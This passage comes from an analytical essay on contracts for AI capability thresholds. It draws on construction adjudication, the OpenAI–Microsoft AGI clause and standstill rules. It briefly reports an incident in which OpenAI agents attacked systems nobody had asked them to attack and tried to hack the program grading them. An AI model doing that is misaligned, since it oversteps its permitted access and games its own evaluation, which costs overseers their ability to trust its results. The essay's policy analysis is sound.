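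OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel in this announcement. Willison inferred from the words about technology progress that the AGI clause had ended, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the panel had ended too. The inference is very strong for the payments, because a finding about AGI cannot end payments that run to 2030 whatever happens. Microsoft's research rights had also depended on the panel, but the announcement did not cover them, so Field's report is the only evidence that they no longer do.

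The companies said the change gave them certainty and simplified the partnership, which is plausible. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value a company whose payments to Microsoft might stop next year or never. A cap and an end date let them work out the most it could owe. In June, OpenAI confidentially submitted the paperwork for a possible listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Microsoft no longer had to fear that an expert panel would end these payments early. The technology commentator Siegler, who described Microsoft as finally free to tear up a prenuptial agreement, also thought the cap would help OpenAI's pitch to investors.

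In February, Altman had called AGI a "near-term thing", which is hard to reconcile with this account. If he meant it, the old clause was valuable to OpenAI, which could have expected to stop paying well before 2030. Perhaps OpenAI doubted that a panel would agree with him. It may also have cared more about the cap and the freedom to use other clouds, or Altman may have been talking up the company's prospects. The published terms don't show how much OpenAI thought it was giving up.

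The vagueness of AGI must have contributed. According to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Later that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI", without much changing in the world, while Nadella was still looking for an economic boom. They disagreed so much that the panel might have spent most of its time deciding what the question meant. The companies replaced the panel with dates, which require no experts. But if vagueness had been the only problem, they could have kept the panel and given it a better question, or chosen something easy to measure, as the sellers of catastrophe bonds did when they turned to wind speeds.

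By then the companies also had less to dispute, because the October deal had already secured Microsoft's access to models built after AGI, which had been its greatest worry. The panel may have served its main purpose when the companies signed the deal, by letting them complete the restructuring without agreeing on what AGI was.

The panel never examined a model, so its history can't show whether experts would have reached a sound answer, how long they would have needed or whether the losing company would have accepted the result. Neither company gave distrust of experts as a reason for the change. The two companies, both well advised, were at first willing to let experts decide a question worth billions of dollars, but later preferred to know the answer in advance.

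A fixed date is less suitable for safety thresholds. It can make sense for a payment to end in 2030 whatever OpenAI has built by then, but safeguards against cyberattacks shouldn't wait for a set date if the model becomes dangerous sooner, so somebody has to assess the model. A more worrying precedent is how easily the companies removed the panel. Two parties can normally change their contract whenever both agree, without consulting outsiders who rely on it for protection. An expert panel on safety would need some protection against removal, such as a requirement that a third party consent to the change.

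### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

AGI may still matter in another of OpenAI's contracts. On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about talks between Amazon and OpenAI. Under the terms discussed, Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing.

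Amazon published the commitment letter two days later in a filing with US securities regulators, with parts redacted. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) confirms the second payment of about $35 billion and the listing condition. It also contains a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon redacted. OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days of this event, and Amazon must then buy all its remaining shares five business days after the notice, subject to the letter's other conditions. The event could be the reported AGI milestone, but the visible text doesn't mention AGI.

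Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This doesn't rule out the reported condition, under which Amazon would have to pay when AGI is reached. GeekWire, a technology news site, took the remark as a sign that the condition was something else, but Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's rights once did.

If the event is AGI, the visible parts of the letter don't provide for an expert to decide whether it has happened. OpenAI, which would receive the money, gives the notice, and a dispute would go to the Delaware Court of Chancery without a jury. Five business days would be far too short for a panel to study a frontier model, but the missing definition could require an expert finding before the event counts. The companies may never need to settle the question, because a stock market listing would also oblige Amazon to buy the shares,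 and the commitment expires at the end of 2028.

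## How does construction get quick binding decisions, and would its timetable suit AI?

On a building site, waiting years for a court can do more damage than a wrong decision. If the owner and the builder disagree about whether a foundation is deep enough, the next crew will soon either pour concrete over the evidence or stand idle. Subcontractors also buy materials and pay wages weeks before they are paid, so a contractor that withholds one instalment can bankrupt a subcontractor that would have won its case two years later.

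Construction contracts therefore provide for technical decisions that take effect at once. The owner's architect or engineer makes many of them. The parties can take the rest to an expert appointed for a single dispute, an adjudicator who must meet a statutory deadline, or a board that follows the project from the start.

### The architect's certificate

Each month under a typical contract, the architect or engineer values all the work done so far, subtracts what the owner has already paid and certifies the difference, which the owner then has to pay. Because each certificate covers the whole job to date, later certificates tend to correct earlier mistakes. If the architect overvalues the brickwork in March, she can value it properly in April and certify less.

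This stops working when the builder goes bust. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), architects had certified payment for defective work on a house. The owner paid, the builder became insolvent, and the owner could not get the money back. He sued the architects, who argued that a certifier, like an arbitrator, should be immune from negligence claims. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the duty to certify fairly does not give an architect an arbitrator's immunity.

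Quick provisional decisions work well as long as someone can undo a wrong one. The owner in *Sutcliffe* had to sue his own architects because the usual way of undoing the mistake was no longer available.

### The expert appointed for one dispute

Under a one-off expert clause, like the one in the turbine example, the parties usually choose the expert only after a dispute has begun. No statute sets a deadline, so a careful drafter puts one in the contract.

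The start is often the slowest part, because an expert who is new to the project has to learn about it. An expert on an AI model would also need secure access to the model before testing anything. The expert's answer is normally final when given, which saves time but leaves no later stage for correcting it. That finality suits a question like the turbine's output better than a question about AI capability, where a better test next month might change the answer.

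### Adjudication in 28 days

Adjudication still allows a dispute to be settled at a later stage. i-law's *Adjudication in Construction Law* traces it to standard subcontracts of the 1970s, in which an adjudicator decided what the main contractor owed a subcontractor until an arbitrator could settle the matter. The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 then gave the parties to most British construction contracts a right to adjudication. The law firm Fenwick Elliott describes the relevant section of the Act as an experiment, because no earlier statute had provided for adjudication of commercial disputes.

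The current text of the Act's *Part II Construction contracts* lets a party give notice of a dispute at any time. The contract must include a timetable that aims to appoint an adjudicator and refer the dispute to them within seven days of the notice. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, starting, according to i-law, when they receive the referral. The party that referred the dispute can allow up to 14 more days, and any longer extension needs both sides' agreement. A decision should therefore arrive about 35 days after the notice, or 49 with the full 14-day extension.

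The adjudicator must be impartial but may investigate the facts and the law without waiting for the parties to present them. The decision binds until a court, an arbitrator or an agreement between the parties finally settles the dispute. If a contract doesn't meet these requirements, a set of government rules called the Scheme for Construction Contracts applies, so a powerful contractor cannot leave adjudication out.

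### Boards that follow the project

Large international projects often use a standing dispute board instead. FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, publishes standard contracts for such projects. Under its 2017 Red Book, reprinted with amendments in 2022, the parties appoint one or three board members, normally within 28 days of the contractor learning that it has won the job. The members read progress reports and visit the site regularly. They can also give informal advice before a disagreement becomes a formal dispute, if both sides ask for it.

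Once a party refers a dispute, the board has 84 days to decide it, unless the board proposes a different period and both parties agree. Both parties must comply with the decision promptly. Either can give a notice of dissatisfaction within 28 days of receiving the decision, which preserves the option of arbitration but does not suspend the duty to comply. If neither does so, the decision becomes final.

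The board has three times as long as an adjudicator, but its members are already in place and know the project. This could be a big advantage in AI, because a panel that had tested a developer's last three models would already have computers, security arrangements and some idea of how the models behave. Newly chosen experts might spend most of an adjudicator's 28 days getting to that point.

### When the decision is wrong

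English judges soon had to decide what happens when an adjudicator makes a mistake. Macob, a groundworks subcontractor on a shopping development in Carmarthen, Wales, claimed that the main contractor, Morrison, had failed to pay an instalment. On 6 January 1999, an adjudicator ordered Morrison to pay £302,366 plus tax and interest. Morrison refused, complaining that the adjudicator had decided two points without inviting its comments. It argued that such a decision had no force until somebody had ruled on whether it was valid.

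Just over five weeks later, Dyson (1999) ruled in *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* that Morrison had to comply in the meantime. The judge accepted that many people would call the statutory timetable "unreasonably tight, and likely to result in injustice". But he reasoned that Parliament must have known this and had left litigation and arbitration available afterwards. Under Macob's subcontract, arbitration could not begin until the whole project was complete unless Morrison agreed, so a groundworks firm on a big site might have to wait years.

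Morrison's argument would also have let anyone who disliked a decision suspend it by alleging unfairness, however weak the allegation. Dyson thought Morrison's own allegation was hopeless. He left room for an exception where an adjudicator decides a dispute that nobody referred, and courts have since also refused to enforce some decisions reached through seriously unfair procedures.

A year later, the Court of Appeal approved his approach in *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), where the mistake was much more embarrassing. Bouygues, the main contractor, had kept back "retention", a share of each payment held as security against defects. If a subcontractor has done work worth £1,000 and the contractor has paid £950 and kept £50 as retention, nothing more is due yet. But an adjudicator who subtracts £950 from £1,000 will order the contractor to pay the £50 early.

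The adjudicator in the Bouygues case made that subtraction with far larger sums. According to the trade magazine Building, he ordered Bouygues to pay its subcontractor £207,741 when the subcontractor should have paid Bouygues £141,254, a difference of almost £349,000. Bouygues asked him to correct the slip, and he replied that there wasn't one. A later article in Building reports instead that Bouygues would still have owed £179,000 if he had not released the retention, and suggests that he may have released it on purpose because the subcontract had ended.

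The judges did not try to find out which it was. The parties had asked him how much was due, and he had answered that question, even if his answer was wrong. The decision therefore stood. (Since 2011, construction contracts have had to let adjudicators correct accidental slips in their own decisions, but that would not help with one who insists there is nothing to correct.)

The Court of Appeal did not make Bouygues pay immediately, however. The subcontractor was in liquidation, and another report in Building says Bouygues argued that it would never recover anything it paid. The court upheld the judgment against Bouygues but, according to Building Law Monthly's *Adjudicator's Decision*, granted a stay of execution, so nobody could collect the money until someone had drawn up a full account of what each company owed the other. The court was willing to let a mistaken decision bind temporarily,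 but only if the mistake could still be corrected.

### How often do losers go to court?

The best recent figures come from Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*. They surveyed 10 of the bodies that nominate adjudicators, which had received 2,264 referrals between May 2023 and April 2024, the most on record. They also surveyed 166 people who work in adjudication and read every reported Technology and Construction Court judgment since October 2011 on enforcing an adjudicator's decision.

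There were 219 such judgments. The court fully enforced the decision in 77% of them, partly enforced it in seven and refused to enforce it in 43. The most common successful objection was that the adjudicator had no power to decide the dispute, which succeeded in 32 cases. Objections that the procedure was unfair succeeded in 20, and ten cases involved both.

That works out at about 17 judgments a year, compared with more than 2,000 referrals in the latest year. Serious court fights look rare, but these figures can't give an exact rate because some referrals never lead to a decision, many cases settle and some judgments go unreported. The court also sends smaller claims elsewhere. In the year to September 2025, the London court transferred 56 adjudication enforcement claims (Vernon and Benz, 2026, *Technology and Construction Court Annual Report 2024-2025 Takeaways*). The 77% success rate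 covers only disputes that were fought to the end, so it probably understates how often losers comply.

The survey supports this. Of 164 people who answered the question, 52% said that none of their adjudicated disputes in the past year had gone on to court or arbitration, and another 18% said that fewer than 5% had. The survey recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, so they are not a random sample, and many had worked on only a few cases that year. Still, most losing parties seem to leave the decision unchallenged, even though the law would let them have the dispute heard afresh. Some are presumably satisfied with a rough answer, and others may have run out of money or patience.

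Adjudication often takes longer than the 28-day limit. Only 16% of Nazzini and Godhe's respondents said 28 days was typical, while 48% said 29 to 42 days and 32% said 43 to 75. Respondents mostly attributed the longer times to the complexity of the disputes. Nazzini and Godhe estimate from the usual fees and hourly rates that an adjudicator typically spends 34 to 47 hours on a case. A panel would need far more time than that, with several people working at once, to draw out the full abilities of a frontier model.

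### What can a developer take back?

If OpenAI had referred Astra to an adjudicator when it issued its warning on 7 August 2026, a 28-day decision would have come on 4 September, a day after the company released the model. A dispute board's 84 days would have run until 30 October. OpenAI needed 25 days to reach its finding after the warning, with its own staff and complete access. If an outside panel were already in place, it could perhaps do the same in 28 days, close to the 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409.

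FIDIC's 84 days would be harder to fit between model releases. Anthropic released Opus models in May, August and November 2025 and February 2026, at intervals of 75, 111 and 73 days, so a board taking 84 days could easily have ruled on a model that its developer had already replaced. Progress has sped up since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. But some questions can't be hurried, such as those in biology that need a long laboratory study.

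A larger difficulty is what happens between the adjudicator's decision and any final ruling. Lawyers sum up adjudication as "pay now, argue later", a phrase that Fenwick Elliott (2016), in *Pay now argue later*, found in parliamentary debates on the 1996 Act. This approach works because money is easy to return. If an arbitrator later finds that the adjudicator was wrong, the winner repays the money with interest, and the loser has been short of cash only temporarily.

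Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it cannot recall the copies people make. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and some users train the safeguards out of it. If a panel decided in March that a model was below a threshold, and found in May, after the weights had been published, that it was above, the correction would be of hardly any use.

A provisional decision about AI should therefore restrict more readily than it permits. A finding of "above the threshold" can take effect at once, because if it is wrong the developer mainly loses time. A finding of "below the threshold" should not allow anything irreversible until the panel has finished. The developer also needs to know what it can do during the standstill, the period in which it may not take certain steps because a decision is pending. Four activities need separate rules.

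| Activity | What can the developer undo? | A workable rule during a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | It can delete new versions | Allowed, with a fixed copy set aside for the experts |
| Internal use | It can stop, but it can't undo an attack or an escape | Safety and security work only, with monitoring |
| Access through an interface | It can cut users off, but not take back what they obtained | Vetted users only, if the panel's interim finding allows it |
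| Publishing weights | Practically nothing | Forbidden |

Developers would be most reluctant to interrupt further training, because idle computers are expensive. The experts can test a fixed copy while training continues, but their finding will then describe a slightly outdated model. Training also needs good security, because stolen weights cause the same problem as published ones.

The incident that alarmed Amodei suggests that internal use can be harmful even though no customer is involved. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but a contract that treated only public release as dangerous would not have covered the incident.

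Access through an interface, where customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers, is in between. The developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a criminal who has already obtained a working attack program can keep it. A short trial with a few known security companies is much safer than a general launch, and it lets defenders start repairing their systems.

Companies can separate these steps when they want to. Anthropic recently delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

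### One referral, day by day

Suppose a developer and its main investor agree that a standing panel of three will decide whether each new model can break into well-protected computer systems unaided. The threshold is breaking into five of ten test systems the developer has never seen. The time periods below are illustrative, though several come from construction.

| Day | What happens | What the developer may do |
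|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's own tests suggest a new model is close to the threshold. It notifies the panel and hands over a fixed copy. | The standstill begins. Training and safety work continue. |
| 2 | The panel confirms the question and starts testing. | No change |
| 12 | The model has broken into three systems. The panel issues an interim finding that it cannot rule out the threshold. | It may give 20 vetted security firms monitored access. |
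| 22 | With better tools, the model breaks into two more systems. The developer gets the results and three days to comment. | No change |
| 28 | The panel issues its final finding, with reasons: the model has reached the threshold. | The standstill ends. General access needs the agreed safeguards, and the weights stay private. |
| 56 | The period for a notice of dissatisfaction ends, and neither party has sent one. | The finding can no longer go to arbitration. |
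| 70 | The developer finishes an updated version and asks for a re-test. | The old restrictions apply to the new version. |
| 80 | The panel reports on the re-test. | The new finding replaces the old one for this version. |

On day 12, the model had broken into only three systems. If the contract had treated that result as a provisional pass and let the developer publish the weights, the correct answer would have come 16 days too late. The interim finding is still useful because it lets defenders begin work while the panel looks for better tools.

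The contract also has to say what happens if the panel is late. Under the FIDIC contract, if the board misses its deadline, either party can give notice of dissatisfaction and move towards arbitration. An AI developer shouldn't be able to treat the panel's silence as permission to publish weights. But if every restriction lasted until the panel decided, a slow panel could block a product indefinitely. One solution is to allow the panel a single 14-day extension, as an adjudicator can have, and then let the developer open its interface under the stricter safeguards while the weights remain private. The clock should stop whenever the developer fails to provide access or information, so that it can't gain by being slow.

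In construction, a party can refer a dispute at any time. The same rule for AI could let an investor in a quarrel with the developer start one standstill after another. Limiting referrals to one per model version, unless someone produces new evidence, would prevent most of this. The investor still needs the right to refer a model, because the developer may prefer to overlook that the model is close to a threshold.

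Findings need an expiry rule as well. A finding that a model is below the threshold becomes less reliable as prompts and tools improve, so it might expire after 90 days, or sooner if the developer adds a powerful tool or trains the model further. A finding that a model is above the threshold should last until a re-test, because otherwise a developer could escape it by making a trivial update and renaming the model. Developers update models too often for a full examination each time, so a short screening test could show which updates need one.

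Having a finding expire after 90 days doesn't help once the model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Before allowing publication, the panel would therefore have to consider what people might get the model to do with next year's tools as well as today's, and it should have more than 28 days to do so.

### The price of waiting, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days

A delay of even a few weeks can matter to a developer. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of its training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. A 28-day standstill is two-thirds of six weeks, and an 84-day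 standstill is twice as long. A standstill on release would let training continue, but the developer would also give up revenue from a finished product.

A standstill also harms people other than the developer. Hospitals and software companies might have used the model to find flaws in their own systems before criminals did. If careful developers accept a standstill and others refuse, customers may move to a rival that has tested its model less. But developers can make use of the time. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the six-week delay helped Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

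On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that included a much longer wait. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. The wait would apply only to this internal use, not to selling the model, and would run for a fixed time whatever an expert found.

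Anthropic is starting with a 14-day period during which, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, safety and security staff can use a new frontier model but researchers may not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The Straits Times sees the gap between the two numbers as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Amodei answers that the company may lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. The gap is understandable if rivals are not waiting at all, but it also shows how weak a voluntary standstill can be. Before this proposal, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the ideas in Amodei's September plan all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. His criticism applies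 more to the 14-day wait than to the 60 to 90 days, because Amodei wants the longer wait to be law.

Others doubt that anyone will slow down. In response to an earlier call from Anthropic, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of it and that Elon Musk in particular would never agree. By September, according to Karpf, Musk and Sam Altman had both reacted favourably to Amodei's plan, although it is much easier to praise a slowdown than to carry one out.

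Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the wait delayed every new generation of models by 90 days, a single generation could use up a quarter to half of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, but the wait would help only if somebody used it to make the models safer. Amodei wants tighter export controls to protect the lead, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it is large enough for reasonable precautions. However, Mowshowitz considers even the best safety practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

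The dates in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract avoided the need for experts, but a fixed wait would still require somebody to decide when it applies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed, and Amodei's wait would cover only models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A developer in a hurry could describe its new model as a modest improvement and skip the wait. A panel could check that description in 28 days, which would fit well within a 60-day wait but not within the 14 days under Anthropic's present rule.

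## How should the question put to the experts be written?

A panel can check whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last one only if the parties have agreed what those words mean. The remit also determines which tests are relevant, how long they take and what a court will compare the answer with if someone challenges it. In the referral described above, the panel was asked whether a model could break into five of ten unfamiliar systems, which the panel could determine in 28 days. If the parties had asked whether the model was "dangerous at hacking", the experts might have spent that time debating what counts as dangerous.

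### Who decides what the question covers?

Experts answer the question set by the contract, but a court decides what that question is. The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011). In that case, Alan Burnell had left Barclays to set up two hedge funds. Barclays invested £250 million in them and became a partner in the firm that managed them. After Barclays withdrew its money, Burnell's side argued that the bank's profit on the £250 million belonged in the pool that the partners shared, which Barclays disputed.

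Under the partnership agreement, disputes about the amount of a profit allocation went to an independent accountant. He could interpret the agreement and decide whether a dispute fell within his authority, and his decision was final. But Burnell first had to allocate the year's profits among the partners, and a partner who objected had to wait 30 days before going to the accountant. Burnell had never made the allocation, so the court held that the accountant had nothing to decide.

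The judges ruled that a court always has the last word on whether a dispute falls within an expert's remit, even if the contract says the expert does. They also declined to read the clause as broadly as English courts read arbitration clauses. Courts read those broadly because they assume that businesses want one tribunal to hear all their disputes. Parties who send some questions to an expert and leave the rest to the courts have clearly chosen two, so a judge starts with no presumption either way. According to Maitland Chambers' *Persimmon Homes Ltd v Woodford Land Ltd (2011)*, a court later applied this reasoning to a clause covering "any dispute arising between the parties" and declined to read even those words literally.

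An AI contract could easily repeat the mistake in Burnell's agreement. If a panel may rule on a model "after the developer notifies it", a developer that never sends the notice can argue that the panel has no power to start. The OpenAI–Microsoft panel had the same weakness. It would be safer to let either party refer a model, or to have a specified test result start the procedure automatically.

Uncertainty about the remit also causes delay, because a party can ask a court to settle it before the expert begins. The court will do so if the disagreement is real and deciding it first is just and convenient. In the Barclays case, 14 months passed between the first hearing and the appeal judgment, and the parties had settled by the time the judges published it. A frontier developer might release several models in 14 months. The law firm CMS comments that an ambiguous scope can make expert determination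 unfit for its purpose because of such delays.

### Law, fact and policy

Suppose the panel has to decide whether a model "has capabilities that make its release unacceptably dangerous under this agreement". This combines a question of law (what the agreement means), a question of fact (what the model can do) and a question of policy (how much danger is acceptable). If the developer loses, it can tell a court that the engineers on the panel misread the agreement, and tell the public that nobody elected them to decide how much danger society should accept. Both complaints would have some force even if the tests were flawless.

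Lord Neuberger, one of the judges in the Barclays case, doubted that businesses would want an accountant or surveyor to decide a point of law without recourse to the courts. His colleagues left the issue open. He suggested that the parties could take the legal point to a court first, or agree in advance whether the expert's view of it would be final. If it isn't final, the expert should explain how the result would differ under the other reading.

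If the wording of a threshold is disputed, the experts could give a finding for each reading. For example, a panel could report that a model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if "without human intervention" allows a person to choose the target, but not if the phrase excludes this. A judge could then choose the correct reading without anyone repeating a month of tests.

The parties can also give questions of interpretation to the expert. CMS's *Energy* describes *Flowgroup v Co-operative Energy* (2021), in which an accountant had to adjust the price of an energy supplier after its sale. Much of the disagreement was about what the contract meant. The court held that her remit covered such questions, so the seller could not reopen the result merely by arguing that she had misread a clause.

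The drafter should define ambiguous words and state expressly that imprecise ones are for the panel to judge. Lord Justice Hoffmann drew this distinction in a telecoms case that the Court of Appeal quoted with approval. An ambiguous phrase has one correct meaning, and an expert who applies another has exceeded the authority the parties gave. If a phrase is imprecise, the expert decides whether the facts fit it. On this approach, "many" systems is imprecise, and a panel could reasonably settle on eight or twenty. "Without human intervention" is probably ambiguous, because it could mean no help at all or no help after the first instruction.

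The parties, or a regulator where the public bears the risk, should settle the policy question before any model reaches the panel.

### Scores, descriptions and outside events

A drafter can base a threshold on a fixed test score, a described ability that the experts judge using all the evidence, or an event that someone else causes or records.

| | Fixed test score | Described ability | Outside event |
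|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The model solves 50 of 100 set tasks | The model can break into well-defended systems unaided | A government agency designates the model |
| How a party can game it | Train on the tasks to raise the score, or test half-heartedly to lower it | Supply selected evidence and argue over adjectives | Delay the event or avoid it |
| How it goes out of date | The tasks leak, or stop resembling real work | The comparison built into it becomes hard to reproduce | The outside body changes its standard |
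| Judgment left to the panel | Very little | A great deal | Very little |

The advantage of a fixed score is that both sides can check the arithmetic, but someone must still use judgment earlier, when choosing the tasks and the pass mark. OpenAI uses scores mainly as warnings. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, but the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

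A contract that fixed the test for five years would probably still be in force after the test had stopped being useful. The panel might have to apply the tasks even if it could see they had become useless, because using a test other than the agreed one is a classic ground for setting a decision aside. A low score may also mean only that the model recognised the test.

A question that describes an ability stays usable for longer, because the experts can bring in new tests as they appear, but their answer is harder to predict. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it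 relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving room for discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain, but it makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. Experts whose decisions are binding would help, because someone other than the company would decide what the vague words mean, though the company would have to accept not knowing that meaning in advance.

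Descriptions also become outdated when they contain a comparison. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and the model's effect on AI research to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Each year it becomes harder to find volunteers who work as people did in 2021.

### What hurricanes and drug mergers can teach

Catastrophe bonds show how an outside event can replace expert judgment almost entirely. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. According to Reuters, opaque terms once led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane. Bond terms have since moved towards measurements that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

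The World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica in 2024. According to Artemis, a news service about such bonds, it pays out if a hurricane passes through one of 19 areas in and around Jamaica with a low enough central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, does the calculation using data from the US National Hurricane Center.

When Hurricane Beryl struck in 2024, Jamaica's prime minister declared the island a disaster area, but its catastrophe bond paid nothing (Insurance Journal, 2025). The air pressure had been "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones", a risk modeller told Fortune (*Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). Hurricane Melissa, which hit in October 2025, met the trigger by a wide enough margin for a full payout, which the World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa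 Paid*, the actuary Xuan You compares the two storms and sees in them both the promise of measured triggers and a key limitation.

Insurers call the gap between a trigger and the actual damage basis risk. Jamaica accepted this risk in exchange for quick money after the worst storms. A World Bank official told Fortune that "the parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." For an AI threshold, the equivalent of Beryl would be a model that scores 49 when the threshold is 50 and then helps to shut down a hospital. A developer also has a good deal of control over its model's test score, whereas nobody controls a hurricane.

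Mergers between drug companies are closer to AI in this respect. The buyer of an experimental drug often agrees to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves it by a certain date, as Reuters notes. The agency's decision settles the medical question for both companies. But the buyer usually controls the application, and if it files late, it may miss the date and avoid the extra payment. A careful seller therefore asks the buyer to promise to pursue approval diligently, and the companies may end up arguing about whether it did.

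A contract about AI could similarly depend on a designation by the US government or the European Commission. This would suit a commercial payment quite well. It would work badly as the only trigger for safeguards, because the American scheme is voluntary and a developer could avoid designation by not asking for it. If the trigger were instead "the first confirmed attack using the model", it would be easy to recognise, but the safeguards would come too late to prevent that attack.

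The most practical question would probably describe an ability and attach a test score to it. If a model solves half of the test's tasks, the panel presumes that it has the ability unless the developer shows that the test was misleading. A lower score would not lead the panel to presume that the model lacks the ability, since poor testing can also produce a low score.

### Two current thresholds, word by word

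OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. Suppose that in a trial of a harmless stand-in task, two of 100 volunteers succeed with the old tools and eight of another 100 succeed with the model. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but 92 of the volunteers who used it still failed. Honest experts could disagree about whether that assistance is meaningful.

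Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons probably related to automation. The table lists some of the words in both companies' thresholds that a panel would have to interpret, with invented examples of tighter wording.

| Words | What the panel would have to decide | Tighter wording |
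|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" assistance (OpenAI) | How large an improvement counts | At least three times the comparison group's success rate, and at least 5% |
| "Novice" (OpenAI) | Whether a "basic relevant technical background" means one biology course or a degree | A list of qualifications for volunteers |
| Tools "available in 2021" (OpenAI) | Whether volunteers may use newer websites and equipment | A stored set of permitted sources |
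| "Fully substitute" (Anthropic) | Whether the model must also choose research directions and manage projects | A list of jobs, each with a standard of quality |
| "Within a factor of 5" (Anthropic) | Whether to compare salaries alone or include researchers' computing | A cost formula |
| "Plausible" that automation caused the doubling (Anthropic) | How likely something must be to count as plausible | A stated probability |

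Adding a worked example to a remit takes a few minutes and can prevent a large error. Anthropic does this very well for the phrase "double the rate of progress", which it explains as making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Without this example, an expert might reasonably have doubled nine and looked for an 18-fold gain.

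Some wording that suits a company policy would cause problems in a contract. Anthropic considers its threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. If a drafter copied that phrase, the panel would have to decide whether Anthropic had made a determination, not whether a condition holds. The remit should also identify the version of the policy it uses, because otherwise the developer could change the question by revising the policy after the experts had started work.

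### When a model solves 44 of 100 tasks

Even a perfectly worded question can produce a borderline result. If the threshold is a 50% success rate on a defined type of task, for example, the experts might choose 100 such tasks at random and find that the model solves 44.

The score is below 50%, but another 100 tasks might have been slightly easier. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 54%. If the experts repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate. Since this interval includes 50%, the test has not shown at the usual scientific standard that the model is below the threshold, let alone above it.

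The answer now depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that its model is below the line, it can't, and the panel treats the model as over. If an investor or regulator has to prove that the model is over, they can't either, and the developer may go ahead. The same would happen with any score from 41 to 59, so a contract that doesn't allocate the burden leaves a wide range of results undecided.

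More tasks would narrow the range. If the model succeeded on 44% of tasks, the experts would need about 270 tasks to show that its true success rate was below 50%. But good tasks are expensive to build, and a larger sample can't correct for a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. These limits are a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, who also has the best access to the evidence.

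### Putting a price on mistakes

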